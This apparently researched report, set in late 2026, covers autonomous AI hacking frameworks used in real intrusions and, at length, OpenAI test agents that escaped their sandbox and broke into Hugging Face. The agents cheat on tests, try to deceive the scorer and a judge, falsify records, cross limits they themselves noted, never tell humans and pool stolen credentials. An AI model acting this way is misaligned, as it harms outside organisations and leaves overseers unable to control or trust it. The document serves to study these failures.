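GTIG also named five open-source frameworks. Kumari writes that attackers were using or testing them, which doesn't establish that they used all five in attacks. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that Google confirmed the use of Cairn and PentAGI against live targets. OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* cites the security company Kaspersky, which saw CyberStrikeAI in attacks on schools and other educational institutions.

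| Framework | How it divides the work | Evidence of use against real targets |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | A planner directs sub-agents through the stages of an intrusion | The FBI, Microsoft and CrowdStrike report intrusions |
| Cairn | Agents coordinate through a shared board | Google saw it in intrusion activity, including against US aerospace |
| PentAGI | Specialised agents, packaged for inexperienced users | Google tracked a customised version scanning organisations in Asia |
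| CyberStrikeAI | One control centre connects models to over 100 tools | Kaspersky saw it in attacks in Africa and Latin America |
| HexStrike AI | More than 12 sub-agents share 150 tools | Google lists it among frameworks that attackers use or test |

The evidence shows hostile use of PentAGI for reconnaissance and scanning for weaknesses between late August and early October 2026, but not a break-in. The evidence for Cairn is stronger because NorForge independently watched a hacker's Cairn agents get into the websites of over 100 companies. In Kaspersky's case, the attackers established themselves in two minutes but needed three to four days to take over the network, so the whole attack did not run at machine speed.

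Some groups are building their own frameworks. One China-linked espionage group used Gemini to design a system that would observe a target, reason about it and act. GTIG saw only attempts to build it and disabled the group's accounts and other assets. Another group used a program that let it switch between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex while it experimented with an automated attack pipeline. Each provider would have seen only part of that group's work.

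### ARTEX in criminal and state hands

ARTEX has the longest record of real victims. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August, according to an FBI alert of 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that in some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim. The FBI considers ARTEX especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. At Larkfield, it might bypass the main booking site and find a forgotten portal for subcontracted drivers.

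ARTEX has no model of its own. Attackers can connect it to Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, but in the installations covered by the FBI's alert, they mostly used cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These models rarely refused when the attacker described the work as penetration testing. The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, saying it was only for authorised tests. Copies remained in circulation, and in early November researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, some of which may belong to legitimate testers.

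State-linked groups and ordinary criminals have both used it. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* gathers the main cases:

- A Chinese-speaking attacker combined ARTEX with Claude Code agents against three large South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.
- South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations and the theft of about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.
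- Microsoft attributed an October attack on customers of the software supplier ConnectWise to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China.
- The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, in a campaign against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries.

Sources differ on the scale of the last two cases. Infosecurity Magazine says the ConnectWise attack gave access to more than 2,250 customer environments, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* says it led to attempted sign-ins to them, and iAfrica also describes attempts. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments, about 7% of the larger number. For Vapor Panda, iAfrica reports at least nine compromised organisations, while The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. Both attribute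 their figures to CrowdStrike. The figures may measure different things, and nine is the safer one.

Amazon recorded ARTEX agents more directly, through decoy systems it ran between 3 October and 5 November. In the largest campaign it saw, the agents searched for keys to AI services and used the stolen keys to continue searching.

These cases establish that ARTEX works against real organisations, but they provide much less evidence about how autonomously it operated. A police count of stolen records doesn't show whether a person chose each bank, steered the agents past an obstacle or left them alone overnight. ARTEX is described as needing minimal human input, but that refers to what the tool can do, and an operator can still supervise it closely.

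### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic can see more of who did what because attackers ran Claude on its servers. In one case in its September 2026 report, attackers broke into a company that provides software over the internet and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which work like temporary passwords, from over 40 organisations. The theft took about 34 hours. Anthropic judged that agents did nearly all the work, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic tightens safeguards to prevent AI-powered phishing and data theft by hackers*.

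In a second attack on a software provider, Claude acted more like an assistant. It helped the attacker understand the provider's login system, create powerful tokens and write tools for exporting data in bulk. The attacker took data from thousands of the provider's customers, many more than in the first case. The number of victims in such attacks depends heavily on how many customers the provider has, so it is a poor measure of the agents' autonomy.

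In a third case, the group GTG-20006, which Anthropic connects to the Russian state, divided the work around an intrusion. It used automated workflows to research and register web addresses, set up servers, send deceptive emails and watch for recipients who were deceived. Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. Some appeared only in the group's plans.

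CyberScoop adds that the same report describes an exploit "foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates. Anthropic concludes that lone operators can now run campaigns that once needed a team of specialists. As a result, according to The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks*, investigators can no longer tell much about an attacker's skill from how sophisticated the attack is.

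The phrase "nearly all of the work" doesn't specify what Anthropic counted, and neither does the "80 to 90%" figure for GTG-1002. Anthropic says attackers in the cyber cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable or Mythos class. The cases therefore don't show what an attacker could do with the strongest models.

### First at what?

Applying the four questions about autonomy narrows Google's claim considerably. A person set exploit_agent's goal, but it is unclear whether a person or the framework picked the targets. The concentration on French media and education suggests that a person chose them, but a framework that searched for sites running one particular program could also produce a cluster if many French sites used it.

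People fixed the overall order of steps in exploit_agent (compare, analyse, write, attack), and the models decided what the changed code meant and how to exploit it. The models therefore had less freedom than a planner that can abandon one route into a network and try another. The claim to autonomy is strongest on the fourth question, because the framework launches its exploits without human approval.

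Earlier cases came close. The six-hour campaign ran without manual intervention months before, yet GTIG wrote in September that it had not seen "fully autonomous pipelines" used against real targets. The difference appears to be that exploit_agent works out the flaw and writes the exploit itself. By contrast, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an attacker whose agent searched for flaws, downloaded published exploit code and tried it on targets. Unit 42 could follow what the agent had done because it had the session logs. At Hugging Face in July, no operator was directing the attack. GTIG's "first" doesn't cover that case because it refers to threat actors, the industry's term for hostile people and groups.

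GTIG's own forecast also suggests that it doesn't consider exploit_agent a sophisticated, fully autonomous attack. Infosecurity Magazine reports that GTIG expects such attacks within three to six months. OKDIARIO gives one to three months for attacks with almost no human involvement, which may be an earlier step in the same forecast. Google is less careful in its publicity piece *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, which also promotes the company's security products.

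exploit_agent is the first system Google has found in an attacker's hands that turns a published fix into an exploit and launches it without human approval. That matters to anyone who is slow to install updates. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly go after known, unpatched flaws, but faster and in greater numbers.

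### Speed at the cost of stealth

GTIG judges that the current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". They leave recognisable traces in network traffic and in the code they generate. The way the chains correct their errors is probably part of the reason. A framework that tests every finding by attacking fails many times, and someone could notice any of those failures.

The noise helps a defender only if someone acts on it in time. The FBI also found ARTEX's traffic noisy, but warned that its speed leaves little time to respond. If Larkfield's monitoring raises an alarm at two in the morning and the first administrator reads it at eight, an intrusion that needs three hours to reach privileged access will already have succeeded.

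GTIG expects the frameworks to become stealthier as they and their models improve. Operators can already make agents harder to detect by having them work more slowly and try fewer things, but this gives up some of the advantage of using agents.

The known cases may also make agent-run attacks look clumsier than they are. Google found exploit_agent and Recon on servers that their operators had left open. Unit 42 could see the attacker's files because the attacker's agent started a file server in its own home directory, exposing everything there. Investigators are much less likely to find operators who avoid such mistakes, so the most careful attacks are probably missing from the evidence.

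## Why OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of hacking ability. Many of the tasks had no solution, OpenAI had trained the main model to keep trying, and the company had switched off safeguards it normally uses. A shared software repository gave the agents an unintended route to the internet, where they found working credentials that other people had left exposed.

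Most of the evidence comes from two reports, both dated 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical account, based on its own records. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts, mostly by having AI agents read them. Their report is a partly independent check on OpenAI's account. OpenAI chose the period they could study and could remove confidential details, and METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

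### Tasks with no solution

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks built from real flaws in ordinary programs, a web browser's engine and the core of the Linux operating system. In each task, the agent receives a vulnerable program's code and an input that triggers the flaw. It must use the flaw to run unauthorized code on a separate target machine, and it proves this by retrieving a secret value called a flag. A second AI agent, the judge, then reads the record of the attempt to check that the first agent used the intended flaw and not an easier one.

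Some software flaws can't be used in an attack. Many of the flaws in ExploitGym came from automated testing, which feeds programs unusual inputs until something goes wrong. This shows that a flaw exists, but not that an attacker can use it to take control. In July, one agent's task involved a flaw in a decompression routine, but the rest of the program discarded the routine's output, so corrupting that output achieved nothing. According to METR, Wang and colleagues estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, which would be about 270 to 360 tasks.

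OpenAI's figure is lower: it found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the tasks, or 22%. Both figures could be right, because a model can sometimes get the flag without using the intended flaw, which makes an impossible task look solved. The estimate of 30 to 40% could also be too high.

The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, and an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This is strong evidence that agents looked for other routes when the intended one failed. It doesn't completely separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of time, because agents also work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the more they reasoned.

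### A model trained to keep going

The main model in the attack was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents. Persistence helps with hard tasks, but when a task can't be done by the intended methods, an agent that keeps trying has only unintended ones left.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring sometimes rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a flaw in the set-up, got hold of the hidden library and earned a reward by copying it. In another, the agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but its tools could not set one. It gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time that way.

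OpenAI later reviewed the model's written reasoning and found that this kind of probing had become more common during one of the training runs. It considers using the shared repository to get online one of the habits the model developed in training. METR did not study the training, so this part of the explanation depends on OpenAI's own review.

### Missing safeguards and a way out

OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because they would have kept it from measuring how well the models could attack. It also left out the standing instructions that tell its commercial agents to stay within bounds and the second model that can review those agents' risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its commercial harness and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the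 test.

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven. An attack of that size could still have done harm, since a single agent found both the exposed Hugging Face credentials and the first flaw in the company's systems.

The agents' sandbox had no direct internet connection. But agents need to install software during a test, so OpenAI gave them access to a repository that fetched software packages from the internet and stored copies. The agents could reach the internet by exploiting flaws in the repository that made it send requests on their behalf.

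Agents had already used the repository to get online in May, and in late June they gained administrator control of it. On 4 July their traffic overwhelmed it. OpenAI then investigated, rebuilt the repository and blocked the flaws it had found. Testing resumed on 7 July with the repository still connecting the sandbox to the outside, and by the next day agents had found another way through.

The remaining weaknesses were outside OpenAI. People had left Hugging Face credentials publicly online, and Hugging Face had flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets. The credentials belonged to ordinary users and did not give access to the company's internal systems, but they let the agents upload datasets that exploited the flaws to gain that access.

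### From the first connection to the stolen code

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access less than six days after they first connected to the internet. The times below are in UTC and come mainly from OpenAI's records. "Workers" are the processes that prepare datasets for display on Hugging Face's site.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach a public website from the rebuilt test environment |
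| 8 July, later | Agents ask one another for test material stored on Hugging Face |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents break into a machine that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left reachable without a login |
| 9 July, 18:14 | Agents find a leaked credential for an account on a storage service, where they then keep tools and stolen data |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares Hugging Face user credentials that it found in a public dataset |
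| 11 July, 04:38 | A specially made dataset causes a Hugging Face worker to reveal internal credentials |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a worker |
| 11–12 July, around midnight | An agent gains administrator-level access to a cluster, a group of machines that Hugging Face manages together |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at once |
| 12 July, 17:28 | A private 731 MB dataset from CyberGym, a test related to ExploitGym, reaches OpenAI's environment |
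| 12 July, 22:59 | Agents connect to Hugging Face's private network |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents copy Hugging Face source code |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |

OpenAI counts 14 credentials shared on 10 July, all with permission to upload, while METR reports that the agent found two working ones. Two would have been enough, since the next step needed only an account that could upload a dataset.

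The attack grew quickly after a method worked. By METR's count, about 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part before the first flaw exposed Hugging Face's internal credentials. The share then rose above 90%. OpenAI calculates that the agents went from running code on one worker to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours.

METR doesn't know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. It thinks something outside the agents ended their runs, because they hadn't discussed a shared deadline. The agents that stopped included the attack's main coordinators, but others copied the source code about 23 hours later. By then the hard work of getting in was over, and a smaller group could use the access and credentials the others had collected.

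### The damage

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and took full control of at least one of the underlying machines. They gained administrator-level access to one cluster and created a highly privileged program in another. In one passage, OpenAI describes the administrator-level access as "read-only", meaning the agents could list what the cluster contained but not change it. They could make changes in the other cluster, since they created the privileged program there.

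The agents also copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services, production databases and internal messaging. On 13 July they used a stolen key to propose a change to the company's private source code. The proposal caused Hugging Face's automated testing system to run the agents' code, but the change never became part of the company's software. If it had, the attack could have reached Hugging Face's users.

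Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The count starts two days before the agents broke into the company, so it probably includes preparation on outside machines. It is a better measure of activity than of harm, because a failed attempt and the theft of a database password could each count as one action.

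The damage to customers appears to have been much smaller. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or CyberGym, and that it had found no effect on other customers' models or data. The agents compromised a Modal customer's machine but not Modal's own systems. OpenAI found no harm to the storage service beyond the agents' use of one user's account.

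### Which models took part

METR estimates that about 95% of the roughly 700 agents in the attack ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI did not plan to release the research model, and only a few of its staff used it. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) mentions "dozens" of agents, which is far too low.

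The research model's agents also did most of the difficult work. They found the flaws in Hugging Face's systems and carried out the main sequence of break-ins. Sol's agents mostly followed them. One reproduced an existing attack on another worker but failed to get further into the cluster. Another used a credential from the message board to read ten rows of a protected dataset.

Sol's agents may also have been less likely to join. OpenAI gave METR 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, including 122 from Sol. If 35 of those 122 agents attacked Hugging Face, Sol's rate was about 29%, compared with about 62% for the research model. These rates are rough because METR rounded the shares it reported, and the difference might come from how long each agent ran. Still, Sol was on public sale and took part once OpenAI had removed its safeguards, so the attack was not entirely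 the work of one unusual prototype.

### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI and METR both conclude from the agents' written reasoning that the agents were trying to pass their tests by cheating. The two organizations disagree about what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face.

OpenAI says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". According to its report, they worked out that Hugging Face might hold models, datasets and solutions related to their tasks. Hugging Face's investigators reached a similar conclusion, according to IBTimes UK. The agents' behaviour supports this explanation. They asked one another for test material on 8 July, before they had any Hugging Face credentials from this round of testing, and the private data they took included material from CyberGym. OpenAI also reviewed reasoning from past training and test runs, and found that agents increasingly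 cheated during the training that led to the research model.

METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, the software that decided whether they had passed. The best evidence is that they already had a way to produce the answers. Within hours of setting up the main message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, and one later confirmed that the method gave the right result. But they had read the paper by Wang and colleagues, which describes the judge that checks how an agent got its flag. They expected the judge to fail them, so they looked for ways to deceive it.

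METR understands that OpenAI was not using the judge, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. Much of the effort that led to the attack therefore went into trying to get around a check that was not in use.

METR also examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. It had AI agents label the reasons in their reasoning, and an agent could have several:

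| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of their own task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of them, and solutions or records of attempts for about 30%. These numbers are weaker evidence than the calculated flags because GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the labels, although Sol agents had taken part in the attack, and METR did not check them closely. METR also found the two main motives hard to tell apart, since a record of another agent's attempt might contain a solution or show what the scorer accepted.

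The sample also contains little information about how the search for credentials began. METR traces it to an agent trying to access a restricted Hugging Face dataset containing another model's attempts at CyberGym tasks. That goal fits either explanation. The agent that first ran code on a Hugging Face worker had an even vaguer purpose. It reasoned that other agents' logs "could have novel exploration" and might help the wider group.

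METR's explanation fits the main phase of the attack better, because it accounts for why the agents kept going when they could already calculate the flags. OpenAI's explanation describes well what the agents searched for and took. OpenAI's report also partly supports METR's view, since it describes models trying to convince the automated grader that they had not cheated.

Whether the attack succeeded depends on what the agents wanted. OpenAI writes that they "successfully completed" their objectives, which is plausible if they wanted test material. If they wanted a general way past the scorer, they may have failed, since METR found no sign that they had discovered one by 13 July. The motive also affects how to prevent a repeat. Keeping solutions off the internet would not have stopped agents that could calculate the answers, whereas removing the impossible tasks would have weakened both motives.

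### Whether they knew it was out of bounds

The agents were told to use one specific flaw and that other approaches would fail. METR searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often described their actions as unintended. It found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it.

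Very few agents held back. METR describes one that refused to join after deciding that another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious. A second agent had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It left the machines alone because of the "huge ethical risks" but kept using stolen credentials.

In another case, an agent found that it could send email from the Modal customer's machine and considered asking a researcher for access to a private dataset. It asked the other agents for permission. An agent called 38148C vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. An agent with the same name had found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and the first flaw in the company's systems. METR says that names on the board usually belonged to a single agent, so this was probably the same agent.

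None of the agents told a human what was happening. Across about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents decided reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it but did not look for one. Some agents also disguised their actions or falsified records of them, though METR found they were nearly always trying to fool automated checks rather than people.

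The samples are too small to show what share of agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced its actions. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents, so some may have treated requests on the message board as legitimate instructions. METR raised this possibility but did not investigate it. Such confusion could help explain why agents joined so readily, but not why they continued after writing that the user had not authorised the attack.

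Agents that recognised the limit usually crossed it anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the wider test never used the board, so they never faced the same choice and are a poor comparison.

### The legal aftermath

In August, 15 US states demanded more information from OpenAI, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. This is wrong because the model was only ever for internal use.

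California has gone further by suing OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, as Lecher reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The state makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety and letting its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. No court had ruled on either claim when the suit was reported in November.

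Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and OpenAI's report contains evidence for this. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, agents got online and used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. An OpenAI team noticed some unauthorised internet access around that time. OpenAI now accepts that some early signs could have led it to act sooner.

It would be harder to prove that OpenAI expected its agents to break into another company's live systems. The earlier agents had misused ordinary users' accounts, which is much less serious. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand the importance of the agents' communication in early July. This may weaken the claim that OpenAI acted knowingly, but it also suggests that important information was not reaching the people who could stop the tests.

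The state describes the attack as one of at least 80 incidents. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, and the complaint says it had made 27 of those cases public. IBTimes UK notes that the figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. The number is relevant to the claim that OpenAI misled the public, because most of the cases were unknown outside the company.

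OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said OpenAI had worked extensively since July to understand and address the problem. Neither point directly addresses the allegation that OpenAI's precautions before the attack were inadequate.

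The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, but it could count them differently. The other demands could cost OpenAI much more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he considers unlawful.

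## How isolated agents came to share access and cooperate

OpenAI ran each of its test agents in a separate sandbox and didn't intend them to communicate. But the sandboxes all used the same software repository, where an agent could leave something for others to read. In May 2026, one agent left a note there asking for a file. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a message board they had improvised in the repository, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

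### From one note to a message board

The note came from a training run on 12 May. According to OpenAI, an agent needed a protein database file for its task but couldn't reach it. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, so it wrote a note in the repository asking anyone who found it to upload it. The next day, other agents exploring the repository found notes like this and began adding their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login, so they didn't need to break into anything to do this.

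By 26 May, information from the notes had helped agents get online. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

OpenAI erased the messages on 6 July, when it replaced the repository after the outage, but agents in the next round of testing soon made a new message board. METR's earliest transcripts from that round begin at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. OpenAI's first record of a message in the rebuilt repository is from 16:01 the next day, about 19 hours later.

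Few agents used that first new board. At about 23:00 on 8 July, an agent called PHASEONE10841, apparently unaware of that board, started another one that grew. It had the impossible decompression task. While looking for another way to pass, it noticed that it could create folders in the repository and that many other agents were using the repository too. It put a request for ideas in a folder's name, where any agent listing the folders would see it.

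Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this board, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. More agents arrived as OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July, and traffic peaked on 11 July, the day the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### How METR reconstructed the board

The investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked from a copy of the board and the transcripts of agents that had used it. The copy contained about 1.2 million entries, because agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. METR rejoined most of the pieces with software and sorted the remaining messages mainly by their opening words:

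| Kind of message, 7–13 July | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination, such as plans, claims and vetoes | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 | 4% |

Agents also posted at least 5,161 files in that week. The table suggests that they mostly asked and told one another things, and gave orders much less often. It probably undercounts orders, because an assignment that began like a reply would count as information.

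The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI, which turned out to cover only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR then took 100 random messages, traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and found a likely author for another six.

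METR's descriptions of how well the agents cooperated are less reliable. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and METR found that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they read about. It warns that this may have made the activity seem more impressive and coordinated than it was. METR also had these agents search every transcript for joint projects and team structures, but its staff had little time to read the results. In addition, agents falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, although METR found only small and obvious tests of this.

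OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The account of the board's origins in May and of what agents did on 19 July therefore comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI also limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators and that this affected some of its editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

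### Finding one another

The board was especially useful to agents that had been working on the same task without knowing it. About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 started the board, another agent with the same impossible task introduced itself there. This agent had a much larger budget, so it could do far more work before its run ended. METR calls it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI withheld the rest of its name.

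PHASEONE10841 decided that the newcomer, PHASEONE[big], could take over its research. It compressed its notes into a file and posted them on the board, and PHASEONE[big] used them to skip an inspection that PHASEONE10841 had already done. Without the board, this work would have been lost when PHASEONE10841's run ended.

Agents also understood one another with little explanation. PHASEONE10841's first message was a string of abbreviations that would have meant little to an outsider, but other agents quickly understood messages like it. METR suggests this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks, so they already shared much of the context that human strangers would have to explain.

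The agents still had to work out how to reach a particular agent. On 9 July, one agent created a mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had become too crowded. This time other agents copied it, and METR counted 19,504 messages sent through mailboxes by the end of 13 July.

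### Pooling credentials and tools

The agents built on one another's discoveries in using the Modal customer's machine. According to OpenAI's records, an agent posted a credential for the software on the machine at 03:32 on 9 July, with instructions for breaking in. Agents were running code there by 08:30, and by 20:16 two of them had a lasting connection with full control. Agents then built and shared tools that let others reach the internet through the machine.

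The agents shared access to Hugging Face even faster. On 11 July, they posted credentials for the company and its cloud services on the message board within 26 minutes of the first flaw exposing them. Agents that used these credentials didn't have to repeat the original discovery.

At Larkfield Freight, one agent might find a finance clerk's password after hours of searching. If it posted the password on a board, hundreds of other agents could start from the clerk's account. Some might look for customer records while others tried to reach the billing database. But they would all depend on the same password, so Larkfield could shut them out by changing it. When Hugging Face cancelled its stolen credentials on 13 July, one agent found that a key had stopped working and posted a warning to the others.

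Agents could also get access from other agents they had never contacted. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found material that earlier agents had left in a publicly readable part of the repository. It included a stolen signing key, which the repository used to recognise genuine credentials, and code for making new credentials. The agents used the key and code to regain administrator control of the repository.

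According to OpenAI, these agents ran on a different internal model from the ones that had attacked Hugging Face. This model belonged to the same family as Astra, the model OpenAI planned to release next, but its later training was different. The case shows that stopping the agents that stole a credential isn't enough if the credential still works and other agents can find it. OpenAI's staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

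### Assigning work

Some agents began assigning work to others, though nobody had put any agent in charge. PHASEONE[big] was the most active early on. It decided in its reasoning that agents should find a way to delegate and "not own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments, mostly for research into how to make a cheated task look legitimate. It often named another agent as the owner of a project, and the owner recruited more agents.

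METR estimates that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators became busier. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share of agents could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, but the result suggests that even the busiest early coordinator didn't direct most agents.

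Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. JAN183411, which had run the first command on a Hugging Face worker, and an agent called LILY divided the attack into "lanes" and assigned agents to them. METR's analysis identified 11 main coordinators. PHASEONE[big] was not a primary coordinator. It sent some agents to check whether Hugging Face's systems also hosted the programs that the agents were supposed to attack in ExploitGym, and seemed to lose interest when they found no connection.

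In METR's sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, only 25 gave an assignment from another agent as a reason for joining. The coordinators may therefore have mattered more for dividing up the work than for recruiting. They also had less control than the planner in a designed framework, which gives workers their tasks. Each agent on the message board had its own task from OpenAI and could ignore an assignment.

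### Reserving and vetoing actions

Because the agents shared machines and files, one could easily ruin another's work. They developed a few code words to prevent this. Agents wrote "HOLD" to ask others to leave something alone or wait, "GO" to approve an action, and "VETO" to block one. An agent could also claim to be the "owner" of a file or project. METR counted 3,810 coordination messages, but that total combines all of these with plans and assignments, so it doesn't show how often agents used a veto.

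In one case, a team of agents had stored a file in the repository and agreed that only one of them, which METR calls B, could change it. The file disappeared and B didn't respond. A teammate, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. D tested its copy, looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, and announced a countdown. Nobody objected, so D uploaded the copy. When B returned, it thanked D and agreed to leave the file alone.

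The rules sometimes limited what agents did to people outside the test. For example, one agent vetoed another's plan to email a researcher. But agents could also treat the absence of a rule as permission. One agent obtained credentials for a cloud service and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to, because nobody on the board had placed a hold on them. Neither OpenAI nor the owner of the credentials had agreed to this.

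The system also relied on agents being who they claimed to be, but any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted as another and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Soon afterwards, agents began using cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that two messages came from the holder of the same key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A signature couldn't show that an agent was entitled to the name it used, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

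### Risking a task for the group

Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. Many concerned the scorer, which an agent normally couldn't observe because OpenAI ended the agent's run before scoring began. Agent 49903 proposed that an agent leave behind a small program that would send information to the board when the scorer started. The agent that did this would gain nothing, and a fault in the program might interfere with its score.

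PHASEONE[big] took up the idea and assigned agents to recruit volunteers whose budgets were nearly exhausted. Early on 11 July, they recruited one called URI23816B, and about half a dozen agents helped it prepare. After URI23816B submitted its task, its program reported the beginning of the command that started the scorer. This is one of METR's clearest examples of something an agent couldn't have learned alone. METR counted 351 messages that looked like reports of this kind, but expects most to be false positives.

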